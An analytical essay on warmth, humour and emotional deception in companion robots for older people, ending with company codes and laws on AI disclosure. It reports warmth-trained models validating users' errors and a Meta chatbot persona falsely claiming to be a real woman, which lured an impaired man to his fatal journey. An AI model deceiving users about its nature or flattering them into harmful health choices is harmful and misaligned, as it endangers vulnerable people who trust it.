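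Several checks support the conclusion that warmth caused the extra errors. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model on one test, so the training had not simply made them less capable overall. Two models trained on cold, direct versions of the same replies stayed about as accurate as before or improved. Instructing two models to be warm, without retraining them, also caused more errors, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

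One objection is that the warm replies may have taught the models to validate people as well as to be kind to them. Warmth and agreement often go together in human conversation, but a developer could try to separate them, for example by rewarding a model for correcting mistakes gently. Ibrahim and colleagues trained for warmth alone, whereas companies usually train for accuracy too. The study's models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are now several generations old. The result held across all five models, but one team trained them all in the same way. An independent test on current models would give a better estimate of how large the problem is today.

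### Health prompts from a friendly robot

Companion robots often face the conditions in which the warm models did worst. Suppose an owner tells her robot after a bad night that she feels miserable, that her blood pressure tablets must be making her forgetful, and that she is going to stop taking them. She may be mistaken, and she wants the robot to agree. A reply such as "That makes sense, you know your own body" would sound kind but could do serious harm.

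The robot could instead say, "I'm sorry you slept badly. Please don't stop the tablets until you've spoken to your pharmacist. Shall I call now?" This is just as warm, but the advice does not depend on how she feels. A writer can script the last two sentences and leave only the sympathy to the language model.

ElliQ's filter for medical advice should catch a remark about stopping tablets. It might miss one that does not sound medical, such as an owner's plan to drink less water to avoid getting up at night. The results for warm models cannot show how often this happens with ElliQ.

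According to Berlinger and colleagues, the company's code of ethics states that users often trust and follow the robot's unprompted recommendations. The code gives no figures, and the company has an interest in the claim because it sells the robot partly as a way to change people's habits. If the claim is true, users may follow wrong suggestions as readily as right ones, which makes any errors more serious.

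Warmth may therefore lead people to trust a robot more while making it less trustworthy. Sympathetic remarks made viewers trust the Auckland robot nurse more, but no experiment described here measured both trust and errors in the same robot, so the combined risk is an inference, and it applies to warmth rather than humour. Jokes made the Auckland nurse seem more frivolous to some people, which might make them more cautious about its advice.

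Older people noticed mistakes in the game with two robots, but the second robot corrected the first one's errors in front of them. A person at home may have nobody to point out that the advice about water was wrong. A robot would help more by saying it is unsure and suggesting they ask a pharmacist than by making a charming joke about its circuits.

### When attachment does no harm

People become attached to pets, old cars and characters in novels, and this is usually harmless or good for them. Dreading a dog's death is not a disorder, and few friends would advise the owner to give up the dog to avoid the grief. Similarly, a person's distress at losing a robot shows that it mattered to them, but does not show that having it was a mistake.

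Attachment may also encourage people to use a robot more and so get more help from it, as Van Maris and colleagues note. A person who is fond of the robot may be more willing to do the exercises it suggests. Fondness can also give pleasure without any health benefit, which seems a good reason for an adult to keep a robot.

Zhao (2025), in *'One child called the robot "my little brother"'*, describes what happened to Luka, an owl-shaped reading robot that researchers gave to 20 families in 2021. Four years later, the children no longer needed its help with reading, but families had kept it as a keepsake, a pet or a companion. The study shows that attachment to a robot can become quite ordinary. However, it involved children in family homes, so it cannot show how an isolated older person would respond.

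The comparison with pets and novels has limits. A dog does not give advice about medicine, and a novel does not rewrite itself to keep the reader up later. Neither passes on secrets, and no company can change a dog's character overnight. These differences do not make attachment to a robot bad, but they mean that its effects depend partly on what a company decides to do with it. (Whether it is wrong for a robot to simulate affection is a separate question, because a deception could be objectionable even if it caused no measurable harm.)

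### Evidence that would separate healthy from harmful bonds

A high score on an attachment questionnaire cannot settle whether a bond is harmful. Researchers would need to find out what happens in the rest of the person's life:

| What to measure | Healthy bond | Harmful bond |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with people | Calls and visits stay the same or increase | The owner turns down company to stay with the robot |
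| Control over use | The owner can ignore it or switch it off | The owner feels guilty or anxious about leaving it |
| The owner's own abilities | The owner can still manage familiar tasks without it | The owner stops doing things they could do before |
| Trust | The owner questions doubtful advice | The owner follows advice that is plainly wrong |
| Loss | Sadness eases and daily life continues | Severe distress persists or the owner stops eating or going out |

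One sign alone would rarely be enough to show that an owner is overdependent on a robot. An owner may make fewer calls because a friend has died, or manage fewer tasks because of illness. Someone who already needs help with medicines is not overdependent just because a robot now provides it. Researchers would therefore need measurements from before the robot arrived and a comparison group without robots.

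To test whether heavy use causes harm, researchers could randomly assign owners to robots that start conversations more or less often. If owners of the chattier robots had fewer visits and calls as a result, that would be much stronger evidence that robots displace human contact than the link between usage time and loneliness in the ChatGPT trial. All owners should be free to start as many conversations as they like, so that the test does not deprive anyone of company.

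Researchers need to test trust by observing behaviour, because people may say they would check a robot's advice and then not do so. The robot could occasionally make a harmless mistake, such as announcing the wrong day for a concert, and researchers could see whether its owner noticed. Researchers would need the owner's consent beforehand and would have to correct the error promptly. Comparing a warm version of the robot with a plain one would show whether a friendly manner makes people less likely to check.

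Distress at losing a robot is the hardest to study ethically, because researchers should not take one away from a lonely person just to see how much it hurts. They could follow people whose robots break, go for repair or reach the end of a lease, and interview them over the following months. Two people with the same attachment score while their robots worked could well react differently to the loss. One might be sad for a week and then ring a friend more often, while the other might hardly leave the house.

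## Does a friendly robot deceive its user?

Emotional deception means leading a user to believe that a robot has feelings or cares about them when it does not. A robot that tells its owner it is glad to see her deceives her only if she believes it. Philosophers disagree about how often people believe such things, and about whether someone who is happier for believing them has been wronged. Humour complicates both questions, because people do not usually expect jokes to be true.

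### Comfort that rests on a false belief

Much of the debate responds to Robert Sparrow, a philosopher, and Linda Sparrow, an aged-care consultant. Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*, argue that it is unethical to use robots as companions for older people. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Robots cannot care about anyone. Caring includes responses, such as crying with a friend, that make sense only for a creature that can itself suffer and die.
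2. So when people feel that a robot cares about them, they are in most cases deluded about it. The delusion may be a conscious belief or an unconscious reaction to the robot's behaviour.
3. Delusion is bad for a person. "We have a duty to see the world as it is," they write, and failing in it is a minor moral fault. More importantly, most people want real love and friendship, not just the belief that they have them.
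4. Comfort that depends on delusion therefore does not improve a person's life, and may harm it.
5. Anyone who deliberately deceives a person in this way treats them as an object to manipulate, even if the aim is to make them happy.

The Sparrows support the third step with the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that offers a convincing illusion of a much better life. Most people would refuse to swap their real lives for it. The Sparrows also make the practical point that people who are wrong about the world cannot get what they want from it. For example, a widow who counts her robot as a friend might not notice that she needs to make human friends.

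The second step is the weakest, because many people enjoy these robots without being deluded. Most of the people who met Pepper in the retirement villages saw it as a machine, and Jan Worrell knows that ElliQ is a robot but still tells it about her day. The Sparrows concede in a footnote that robots might amuse people who fully understand them, but they compare this pleasure to an interesting view from a window and doubt that it would do much lasting good. They wrote in 2006 that no existing robot could hold a normal adult's interest for more than a few hours, which is no longer true.

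Humour largely falls under that footnote, so the argument applies much better to a robot's sympathy than to its jokes. People can enjoy the joke that a factory forgot ElliQ's legs without believing it. When the robot tells a grieving woman that it wishes it could hug her, more of the comfort may depend on her believing that it means it.

The Sparrows could reply that Worrell's unconscious reactions still count. She may know what ElliQ is and yet feel, when it asks about her day, that somebody wants to hear the answer. Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel argue that such a reaction involves no false belief, because people respond to emotional cues automatically, before forming any view about what causes them. This seems right for a passing feeling, since someone who cries at a film has not mistaken the actors for their characters. It is less convincing if a person stays at home so that the robot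 won't be lonely, because she is then acting on a belief that it can be lonely, even if she would deny it.

The fourth step is also too strong. Nozick's machine replaces a person's whole life, whereas a robot might take up half an hour of it. The Sparrows accept that happiness is good, other things being equal. Their argument gives a strong reason not to treat a robot's affection as a substitute for human company, but a weaker reason to deny that affection to someone who also has human company.

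One proposal is to settle the matter by asking older people. A representative group would spend time with experts, including critics of robots, and then vote. They would choose between robots and realistic alternatives, such as human care for fewer hours, rather than between a robot and nothing. The surveys of ElliQ's owners fall well short of this, because they covered people who had already accepted a robot.

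### Whether friendliness needs feelings behind it

Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at MIT, objects that a robot can perform affection but neither understands what its owner says nor needs anything from the owner. "Simulated feeling is never feeling, simulated love is never love," she wrote in 2010. Her criticism applies directly to Skuler's hope that owners will form deep, reciprocal relationships with ElliQ, because she thinks a robot cannot reciprocate.

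Some of her argument does not apply well to older people. In 2017 she warned that robots offer children companionship "without the demands of friendship" and so may stop them learning empathy. An 85-year-old woman has already learned empathy. A robot might still make her less patient with friends who forget to ask how she slept, but that is speculation.

The philosopher John Danaher rejects the idea that feelings must lie behind the behaviour. In *Robot Betrayal*, he points out that people cannot inspect a partner's feelings directly, so they judge them by behaviour. He argues that they should judge robots in the same way. If a robot behaves like a friend consistently and completely enough, its user is justified in treating the friendship as real. Danaher calls this view ethical behaviourism, and it concerns what counts as good evidence of feelings rather than what feelings are.

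One objection is that people have evidence about robots besides their behaviour, such as knowing that a writer typed the line and an animator timed the bow of the head. Danaher replies that facts about what something is made of should not outweigh its behaviour. Some people have much less brain tissue than usual but behave normally, and nobody doubts their feelings are real.

Even if that reply works, it does little to defend the robots on sale now. Someone who had missed a friend might ask where she had been or save up news for her. A robot that says "I missed you" because a sensor has detected the front door opening has done none of this. Danaher would probably call its affection incomplete rather than false. That is generous, since most listeners would take the robot to mean that it missed them while they were out, which is untrue.

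In *Are emotional robots deceptive?* (2012), the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh divides the charge of deception into three claims: that the robot intends to deceive, that its emotions are unreal, and that it pretends to be a kind of thing it is not. He thinks a robot's emotional responses should suit the situation but don't have to be authentic expressions of an inner self. People already accept artificial emotion from talking animals in films. He also accuses the critics of paternalism, because they tell people who are enjoying a conversation that the experience is an illusion. Still, he advises designers who want people to trust their robots to avoid provoking the charge of deception.

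Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, develops this into a comparison with stage magic. The designer and the user create the illusion together, so both have some responsibility for it, although he acknowledges that some people have more power than others to shape the performance. This describes Worrell's evenings with ElliQ quite well, since she plays along and knows roughly how the illusion works.

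But a magic show ends, and the audience chose to come. ElliQ starts conversations itself and mixes its performance with practical information. It can say "I only eat electricity" and, perhaps a minute later, "You have already taken your tablet" in the same voice, so the owner has to work out which remarks belong to the act. Most people can do this easily, but someone who can't is no longer knowingly taking part in the performance.

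### Deception that nobody intended

Some philosophers would say that ElliQ deceives nobody, because its makers do not mean to mislead. Tom Sorell and Heather Draper define deception as intentionally creating false beliefs. They would call a robot deceptive only if its design misled people into thinking it was a real human or animal. Few robots would meet that test, and ElliQ, which looks like a lamp, certainly wouldn't.

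Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, argue that deception doesn't require intent, because what matters is whether someone ends up with a false belief. A moth's camouflage fools birds although no moth planned it. Care homes give baby dolls to some people with dementia, who may believe that the doll is a real baby, try to feed it and even give up their own bed for it, although the manufacturer only meant to make a toy. By the same reasoning, a robot deceives its user if it creates the illusion that it cares, whatever its designers intended.

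Amanda and Noel Sharkey think that whether such deception is wrong depends on its effects on individuals and society. They worry that people may neglect friends for a robot they think cares about them, and that relatives may visit less because they think the robot is meeting the person's needs. They also worry that people will overestimate what a robot understands and trust it with decisions it cannot make. In 2012 they had already concluded that robots could improve older people's lives if introduced with foresight and careful guidelines.

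The Sharkeys' definition is practical because researchers can ask users what they believe without having to guess what a designer intended. It also suits humour, since a writer may think a line is obviously a joke while an owner takes it literally. But the definition is very broad, and would count a man as deceived if he decided that his robot vacuum cleaner was fond of him. A woman who discovers that she was wrong about her robot for two years may also reasonably object to having been fooled, even if she was happy during that time, and judging deception only by its effects overlooks this objection.

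A deception can be foreseen without being intended, an idea from *Robot lies in health care* (Matthias, 2015) that makes blame easier to assign. A company that has its robot say "I love you" may only want to be charming, but it can predict that some owners will believe it. The Sharkeys hold developers and sellers partly responsible for harm they should have foreseen. A company that updates its robot every few weeks and keeps records of conversations is much more likely to foresee such harm than a doll manufacturer is.

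### Hidden abilities and broken trust

Danaher defends robots that appear to have feelings but is much more critical of robots that conceal what they can do. He discusses a robot that turns its eyes away from someone while a hidden camera keeps recording. People naturally take the averted eyes to mean that the robot is not watching them.

Danaher thinks such concealment can amount to betrayal. Friends and relatives owe one another loyalty because of their shared history, and he argues that a robot can build a similar bond by sharing moments with people, helping them and laughing with them. On this account, a funny robot may owe its user more than a dull one does, because humour helps to create the trust that concealment would betray.

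Suppose a woman takes a third biscuit and her robot says, "Your secret's safe with me." It then adds the biscuit to a food diary that her daughter can read. The line is plainly a joke, but the woman could reasonably conclude that the robot will not tell anyone. The same joke would be harmless from a robot that kept no diary. A writer therefore needs to know what data the robot collects before giving it lines about secrets.

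Danaher also asks whose purposes a robot's signals serve. He compares such a robot to Christian in *Cyrano de Bergerac*, who woos Roxane with another man's words. A companion robot might tell its owner one more joke at bedtime because she seems low or because its maker wants longer conversations to show investors, and she would hear the same joke in either case.

One can accept this part of Danaher's argument without believing that robots can be friends. He notes that lawyers and trustees owe their clients a legal duty of loyalty that doesn't depend on friendship. A company that invites a lonely person to confide in its robot is asking for similar trust, and that seems reason enough for it to be open about where the information goes.

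### What people condemn in surveys

*Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024), by Andres Rosero and colleagues, tested Danaher's categories on 498 people recruited online, with an average age of 37. Each person read one of three short stories, rated how deceptive the robot was and how much they approved of its behaviour, then explained how they would justify what it did.

| Type of deception | What the robot misleads people about | Story | Response |
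|---|---|---|---|
| External state | The world around it | A care robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her late husband will be home soon | Generally approved |
| Superficial state | A feeling or ability it lacks | A shop robot complains of pain while moving furniture | Not approved |
| Hidden state | An ability it has | A robot housekeeper secretly films a visitor | Rated most deceptive and approved of least |

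People found the lie about the husband and the pretence of pain about equally deceptive, but approved only of the lie. So they do not seem to condemn all deception. Scimex's media release *Is it ok for robots to lie?* reports that people accept lies that spare someone pain, but not lies about what a robot can do. This is closer to the Sharkeys' concern with effects than to the Sparrows' duty to see the world as it is. The responses to secret filming support Danaher, but the responses to feigned pain count against his view that displays of feeling are usually not deceptive. Many who read about the filming also blamed someone other than the robot.

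The researchers used only one story for each type of deception, and the stories differed in much besides the type. The robot that complained of pain got out of a job, which a person then gave to somebody else. People might have approved of a robot that says "I missed you" because it at least offers the listener something pleasant. To find out, researchers would need to keep the setting and the motive the same and change only what the robot is deceptive about.

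The participants were also judging a robot that had deceived somebody else, and they might feel differently if it had lied to them or to their mother. The few people in the retirement villages who felt that Pepper had been deceptive did not mind, but Pepper had shown only mild emotion.

Danaher cites experiments by Bertram Malle, John Voiklis and colleagues in which people expected robots, more than humans, to focus on outcomes. People might therefore be more willing to accept a white lie from a robot. But those experiments concerned life-and-death dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several, and may not be very relevant to how a robot should greet someone. Danaher adds that people's expectations of robots do not settle what they ought to accept.

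### Whether a joke counts as disclosure

ElliQ's maker relies mainly on humour to remind users that the robot is a device. For example, ElliQ jokes that it only eats electricity, which is more or less true. But most owners already know that it is a machine. They are less likely to know whether it has any feelings, how much it understands and who can read what they tell it, and they can't learn this from the joke.

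The joke may also make the robot more charming, as similar jokes did for the AI stand-up comedian, but that alone does not make the joke dishonest. A magician can announce that everything is a trick, and the audience will enjoy the show just as much. Coeckelbergh describes how, in 1993, the software designer Bruce Tognazzini compared computer interfaces to stage magic and asked designers to be honest about their illusions.

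It is a problem if a company counts a joke as protection against attachment, because a joke that makes people fonder of the robot could make them more attached. Plain reminders might not work either. Matthias Scheutz, who researches human–robot interaction, has suggested a law requiring robots to keep telling users that the robots are only machines without emotions. The Sharkeys doubt that this would prevent attachment and say it could spoil the comfort some people get from a robot pet.

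A more realistic aim for disclosure is that users have accurate beliefs about the robot, however fond of it they are. Jokes can help a little if the robot has already stated the facts plainly: "I'm a machine. I don't have feelings, and I keep a record of what you tell me." After that, a line such as "No lunch for me, I'm plugged in behind the sofa" reminds users that it is a machine without suggesting that it has feelings.

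Researchers could test whether a robot's jokes about being a machine work as disclosure by giving new owners a robot that makes such jokes, one that gives plain reminders, or one that does both. After a month, they could ask the owners whether the robot gets lonely when they go out, whether it ever misunderstands them and who can see its records. If the owners who heard only jokes gave less accurate answers than the others, the jokes would not be working as disclosure, even if people liked them. None of the experiments described so far has done this.

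### "I missed you", a laugh and a grandchild

Companion robots say many things that are less clearly true than the line about electricity. Knowing what listeners expect from each kind of remark helps in judging them. Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell, whose account Danaher builds on, argue that a speaker deceives by breaking the normal rules of a conversation for an ulterior purpose. Those rules do not always require strict truth. For example, a guest who praises a dry cake is being polite, and the host probably knows it.

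An owner who understands her robot can hear "I missed you" as a warmer form of "Welcome home". The phrase is then no more deceptive than "Dear" at the top of a letter from the bank. It is harder to defend if the company added it to make her feel bad about going out, or if she comes to believe that the robot really minds. Dementia may make that belief more likely, and she could cut a walk short because of it. The robot could instead say "Welcome home, it's been very quiet here", which is true and nearly as friendly.

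Though it seems more innocent, a robot's laugh at its owner's joke implies both that the robot is amused and that it got the joke. The robot is never amused, but it may have got the joke, because language models can often recognise one. If it laughs only when its software has recognised a joke, the laugh carries some information. If it laughs whenever its owner does, she may conclude that it understands her much better than it does, which is the kind of overestimate that worries the Sharkeys. She might then rely on it to understand something important.

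Robert Sparrow's later work suggests another loss, because it distinguishes genuine acknowledgement of a person's worth from an imitation of it. A woman whose friend laughs at her joke learns that somebody finds her funny, whereas if a robot laughs, she learns at most that a program has classified her remark as a joke. Still, the robot's laugh may encourage her to keep joking, and she can share her better jokes with friends.

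Shared laughter may be among the safer things a robot can offer people with dementia, because they can enjoy it without having to believe anything about who is laughing. The main risk is that the robot laughs at the wrong time. If a woman says that a man has been in her bedroom, the software might mistake this for a joke when she is frightened, or when it is true.

A grandchild persona, such as Hyodol's, goes further because the whole character is fictional. An owner who knows this can enjoy playing grandmother, much as people enjoy a novel. An owner who believes the child is real may save food for it, like the people who gave up their beds for dolls, though she may also get real pleasure from looking after it. Every new line in the child's voice reinforces her mistake, so a talking robot could mislead her more persistently than a silent doll. Writers who keep the persona should at least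 avoid lines about being hungry, cold or frightened, which she might feel she had to act on.

### Consent and dementia

All these cases become harder when the user cannot remember what the robot is. Many people would consider a single explanation at installation enough for consent, but a person with dementia may have forgotten it by the afternoon. Repeating the explanation could upset her each time, but if nobody repeats it, she will be left with a false belief about what the robot is.

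Matthias argues that deception by a robot is sometimes permissible in health care, and occasionally the right thing to do. The deception must meet four conditions. It must serve the patient's best interests, increase the patient's autonomy, do no harm and be transparent. A deception can be transparent if the person agrees to it in advance, as the audience does at a magic show. For someone without cognitive impairment, a robot with pretend feelings could meet this condition if it explained them at the start and offered a way to turn them off.

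The condition about autonomy is harder to meet. A robot that coaxes a man into a walk by pretending to be curious about the garden may help him stay mobile, and so give him more choice about what he does. A line that only keeps him talking to the robot doesn't give him more choice. Many of the warm remarks in a companion robot's script would probably fail this condition even if they were harmless, which suggests that it is too strict for small talk. It makes more sense for deceptions that change what a person does.

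Coeckelbergh (2015), in *Care robots and the future of ICT-mediated elderly care*, leaves more to the judgement of carers, who he thinks should normally treat older people as able to decide for themselves. But he accepts that a carer might let someone with cognitive impairment take a robot pet for a real one if this encourages contact with other people or gives her some happy moments. Such deception should come "in small doses". He sees a greater danger in disengagement, where people lose touch with the world and one another. He compares a robot to a television, which a family might watch together or use to avoid talking.

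This is sensible for a care home, where somebody can see whether the robot is bringing people together. It works less well for a woman alone with a robot that speaks dozens of times a day, because nobody is there to limit her exposure. Coeckelbergh also expects future generations of older people to be used to digital technology and so less likely to feel deceived by it. Familiarity may well help, but it would not protect someone who could no longer understand what the technology is because of dementia.

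Robots could partly follow the guidance written for human carers. Britain's Newcastle model accepts lying to people with dementia only in selected cases, with caution and solely in the person's interest. Some guidance also treats a lie as more acceptable if the person with dementia introduces the fiction, for instance by speaking of a dead husband as though he were alive. A robot could follow a similar rule by never introducing a fiction itself. If a woman asked when her husband would be home, it could say, "Tell me about him," to avoid both lying and telling her again that he had died. A carer would still have to check whether that reply calmed her. Participants in the survey approved of the outright lie, but they could not tell from the story whether the woman then spent the evening waiting for her husband.

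Some limits should apply regardless of the user's diagnosis. Santa Clara University's *Older adults, carebots, and deceit* states that manipulation is never justified and warns that deception may leave people feeling betrayed. A University of Nottingham thesis, *Care robots in residential homes for elderly people*, treats "fake compassion", in which a robot appears to care for patients but does not, as a separate moral problem.

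The best time to ask a person how she would want a robot to behave is early, while she can still weigh up the question. She could say whether she would want it to play along if she one day mistook it for a child, and whether she would mind it joking about her memory. She may later enjoy something she once found demeaning, so a carer should also watch how she responds, and take the robot away if she seems frightened of it or worried about its welfare.

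### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

In August 2025, Reuters reported the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey. A stroke had left him cognitively impaired, and he had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. He had been exchanging Facebook messages with "Big sis Billie", a flirtatious character generated by Meta's AI. Billie was a text-only chatbot, not a robot.

The character repeatedly told him that it was a real woman, invited him to visit and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he packed a suitcase and hurried out in the dark to catch a train, although his family tried to stop him. He fell on the way, injuring his head and neck, and died after three days on life support.

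The chatbot deceived him about what it was and about the world, because no woman was waiting at that address. None of the defences above would excuse this, since he was not knowingly taking part in a performance and the deception served neither his interests nor his autonomy. The case fits the Sharkeys' point that deception needs no intention, as there is no sign that anyone at Meta planned to lure him to New York. But the company could have foreseen that some users would believe a character that claimed to be real. Reuters found that Meta's internal rules did not stop its chatbots from making that claim.

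The case also shows that a written label can fail. The chat carried a notice that AI had generated the messages, but the character contradicted it in a friendly, personal way, and he believed the character. A person with impaired memory or judgement may give more weight to the latest message than to small print further up the screen.

One death cannot show how often this happens, or whether an older person without cognitive impairment would have set out for the train. He might have fallen on any journey, but without the character he would have had no reason to make this one. The case is weak evidence about companion robots, because a robot on the kitchen table can hardly claim to be waiting in an apartment in New York. On other matters, though, a voice in the room might be more persuasive than text. The case is not evidence against humour either, because the character won his trust by flirting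 rather than joking.

A joking robot could still make a related mistake. If its owner asks, "Are you real?", a language model playing a witty character might answer, "Last time I checked!" A user who understands what the robot is would probably smile. Someone in Wongbandue's position might take it as a yes, so the robot should stop playing the character and say, "No, I'm a machine."

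## Safeguards: company codes and laws

Intuition Robotics promises that ElliQ will never claim to be human. The company's code of ethics has no legal force, but laws in Europe, China and some American states now require companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine. These rules restrict false claims and some kinds of manipulation, but they barely limit how charming or affectionate a robot may be.

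### The six principles of ElliQ's code

The company's founder drafted the first version in 2016, before the robot existed. Intuition Robotics' *Building responsible AI* gives the current text, from May 2026, and Berlinger and colleagues comment on it principle by principle. None of the principles mentions humour, although Skuler told AARP that machines need to "get a person's sense of humor" to relieve loneliness. Each one still limits what the robot's writers can do. The forbidden remarks in this table are invented:

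| Principle | Main requirement | A remark it should rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and authenticity | The robot never poses as human and is open about its limits | "I lay awake worrying about you" |
| Benevolence and well-being | It influences people only for their own good | "One missed tablet never hurt anybody!" |
| Trustful relationship | It never uses the relationship to sell | "My best jokes are on the premium plan" |
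| Human connection first | It encourages contact with people and limits its daily approaches | "Why ring Margaret when you've got me?" |
| Control of private data | It shares data only with explicit permission | A joke to the user's daughter about what he ate |
| Etiquette and dignity | It takes account of who else is in the room | A quip about bladder medicine in front of a guest |

The transparency principle is the hardest to apply to warm remarks. Berlinger and colleagues explain that the code lets ElliQ talk in human ways as long as it does not pretend to be human. "I'm glad you're back" does not claim that ElliQ is human, but it does imply that ElliQ has feelings. The code forbids deceiving users about the robot's "nature" but does not specify whether that includes feelings.

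ElliQ is also supposed to remind people that it is a robot, especially if it detects that they are confused. At that point its writers have to drop the joke. If a man asks whether the robot gets cold at night, it might be funny on most days for it to reply, "Only when you're stingy with the heating." But if he has just fetched it a blanket, it should tell him that it is a machine and can't feel the cold.

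The principle on benevolence, which the company added in 2026, states that users' wishes should govern the robot's unprompted suggestions "when possible". A relative can propose a goal, such as a daily walk, but ElliQ promotes it only if the user agrees. By the same reasoning, a user should be able to ask for fewer jokes or none.

The code's ban on selling covers "upselling", or persuading a customer to buy more, but does not mention persuading one not to cancel. If a woman decides to end her monthly lease and the robot asks, "Who's going to laugh at your stories now?", it is using her affection to protect its maker's income, even though it is selling her nothing new. The code also promises companionship "free from commercial interests or ulterior motives", which ought to rule this out, but an explicit rule about cancellations would be clearer.

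The limit on daily approaches does not specify a number. It restricts how often the robot starts a conversation, but not how long the conversation lasts. Berlinger and colleagues recommend limiting the time people spend with companion robots, which would be stricter. A limit on approaches does make writers ration their jokes, since an unprompted joke may use up an approach in which the robot could have suggested calling a friend.

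Berlinger and colleagues take this principle to mean that companies' metrics and advertising should not put interaction with an AI ahead of interaction with people. Intuition Robotics' marketing seems to conflict with this, because it advertises more than 55 daily interactions per user and compares this with 6.3 for ChatGPT. The company may still be keeping to its limit, which could be generous. Figures on how often owners ring their families would be better evidence that human connection comes first.

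The paper analyses documents and does not test the robot, so it cannot show whether ElliQ follows the code. Its two authors from the company, Skuler and the product lead Gili Ilan, also helped write those documents. An outside team could learn more by asking several robots "Do you love me?" and "Are you lonely when I go out?" over a few months and publishing the answers.

The code also doesn't provide for an outside body to enforce it. Skuler preferred a shared code to an internal "ethics police" that would approve every feature. That is understandable in a small company, but it means that people who want the robot to be popular decide when one of its lines is too affectionate.

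### The British standard BS 8611

BS 8611 is a British guide to the ethical design of robots, first published in 2016 and revised in 2023. Designers who follow it handle ethical problems much as engineers handle physical dangers. They list possible hazards, such as deception, loss of trust and addiction, then judge the risks, reduce them and check that the measures work.

One hazard of a joking robot is that its owner might take a joke literally. A team could test the robot's lines on people with mild memory problems and cut any that mislead listeners. This is more demanding than adopting a principle about honesty, because the team has to find out what listeners believe. But companies can ignore the standard, and it does not specify how much warmth is too much.

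### Which laws cover a companion robot

This section uses an invented robot called Pip to compare the laws. Pip sits on the kitchen table of Harold, an 84-year-old widower. It remembers that his knee hurts and asks every morning how he is feeling. It jokes that it would drive him to the clinic if it could get down from the table. At night it says, "I care about you, Harold."

These were the main rules in force in December 2026:

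| Rule | In force since | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, bans on manipulation and exploiting vulnerability | 2 February 2025 | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, disclosure | 2 August 2026 | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| New York's AI companion law | 5 November 2025 | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
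| China's measures on humanlike interactive AI | 15 July 2026 | Up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), or an order to stop the service |

LexBlog gives the starting dates of the two American laws, and *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026) confirms the starting date of the Chinese one. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The disclosure duty for chatbots still began in August, the date given earlier in IAPP's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*.

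The EU's disclosure rule applies to AI systems that interact directly with people, so it covers Pip. New York's law is narrower. According to the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), an AI companion must simulate a sustained humanlike relationship by remembering past interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. Pip does all three. These criteria concern warmth rather than humour, so a robot that told jokes but remembered nothing and never asked after Harold would fall outside the law.

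California's companion chatbot law may cover some tabletop robots. The text in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025) excludes a stand-alone device that works as a speaker and voice assistant only if it neither sustains a relationship across several interactions nor produces replies likely to stir the user's emotions. ZwillGen, a law firm, concludes that the law applies to any system capable of meeting someone's social or emotional needs.

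On that reading, the law covers both Pip and ElliQ. Intuition Robotics would find it hard to argue that ElliQ is exempt, because it advertises an average "relationship length" of more than 600 days. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that companies may disagree about what counts as a sustained relationship, but a speaker that only sets timers and occasionally tells a joke would probably not be covered.

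China's measures cover services offered to the public that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. They include voice conversation and make no exception for robots, so they would cover Pip if a company offered it there. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) note in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* that Chinese regulators deal with the physical safety of humanoid robots in separate standards.

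### What the robot must disclose

The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires a "clear and conspicuous" statement, spoken or written, that the user is not communicating with a human. The company must provide it at the start of an interaction, though it need not do so more than once a day. If the interaction continues, the company must repeat the statement at least every three hours. Pip's joke about the table would not meet this requirement, but "Morning, Harold. I'm a robot, not a person" would, and the joke could follow. ElliQ's remark that it only eats electricity would probably be too indirect.

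California requires a notice only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. Few people would make that mistake about a small machine that complains it can't leave the table, so Pip's maker probably doesn't have to give Harold one. This is likely true even if he has dementia and does take Pip for a person, because the law refers to a reasonable person, not the actual user. The company must still warn him that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, but this is of little use to Harold because he is 84.

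The EU AI Act has a similar exemption for systems that are obviously artificial to a reasonably observant person. But under the Act's preamble, companies should consider age and disability when a system is meant for vulnerable groups, so Pip's maker would be unwise to rely on the exemption. The company must make the disclosure no later than the first interaction, and the Act does not require it to be repeated.

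China requires providers to make clear that users are dealing with AI, not a person, and to remind them again prominently if they show signs of excessive dependence. Providers must also give continuous users a reminder about the time every two hours. Pip speaks for a minute or two at a time, so it would seldom trigger this rule or New York's three-hour one.

Washington, where Medicaid pays for ElliQ, will have a stricter rule than California. Its law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Gluck, *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws*, 2026) and requires disclosure in all contexts, even when users are obviously dealing with a machine (Morgan Lewis, *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions*, 2026). Users will also get a reminder every three hours (Axios, *Washington to require AI labels and set limits on chatbots*, 2026).

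### Manipulation and emotional dependence

The EU bans AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour so that they make decisions they would not otherwise have made. It also bans AI that distorts behaviour by exploiting a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the AI causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

"I care about you, Harold" would not normally come close to that. But if Pip said it would be frightened on its own whenever Harold left for a hospital appointment, and he started to miss his treatment, its maker might be breaking both bans. The bans cover a system's effects as well as its purpose, so they might apply even if the maker had only wanted Pip to sound sweet. A regulator would still have to show that Pip's remarks had changed what Harold did, which would be difficult if he also disliked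 hospitals.

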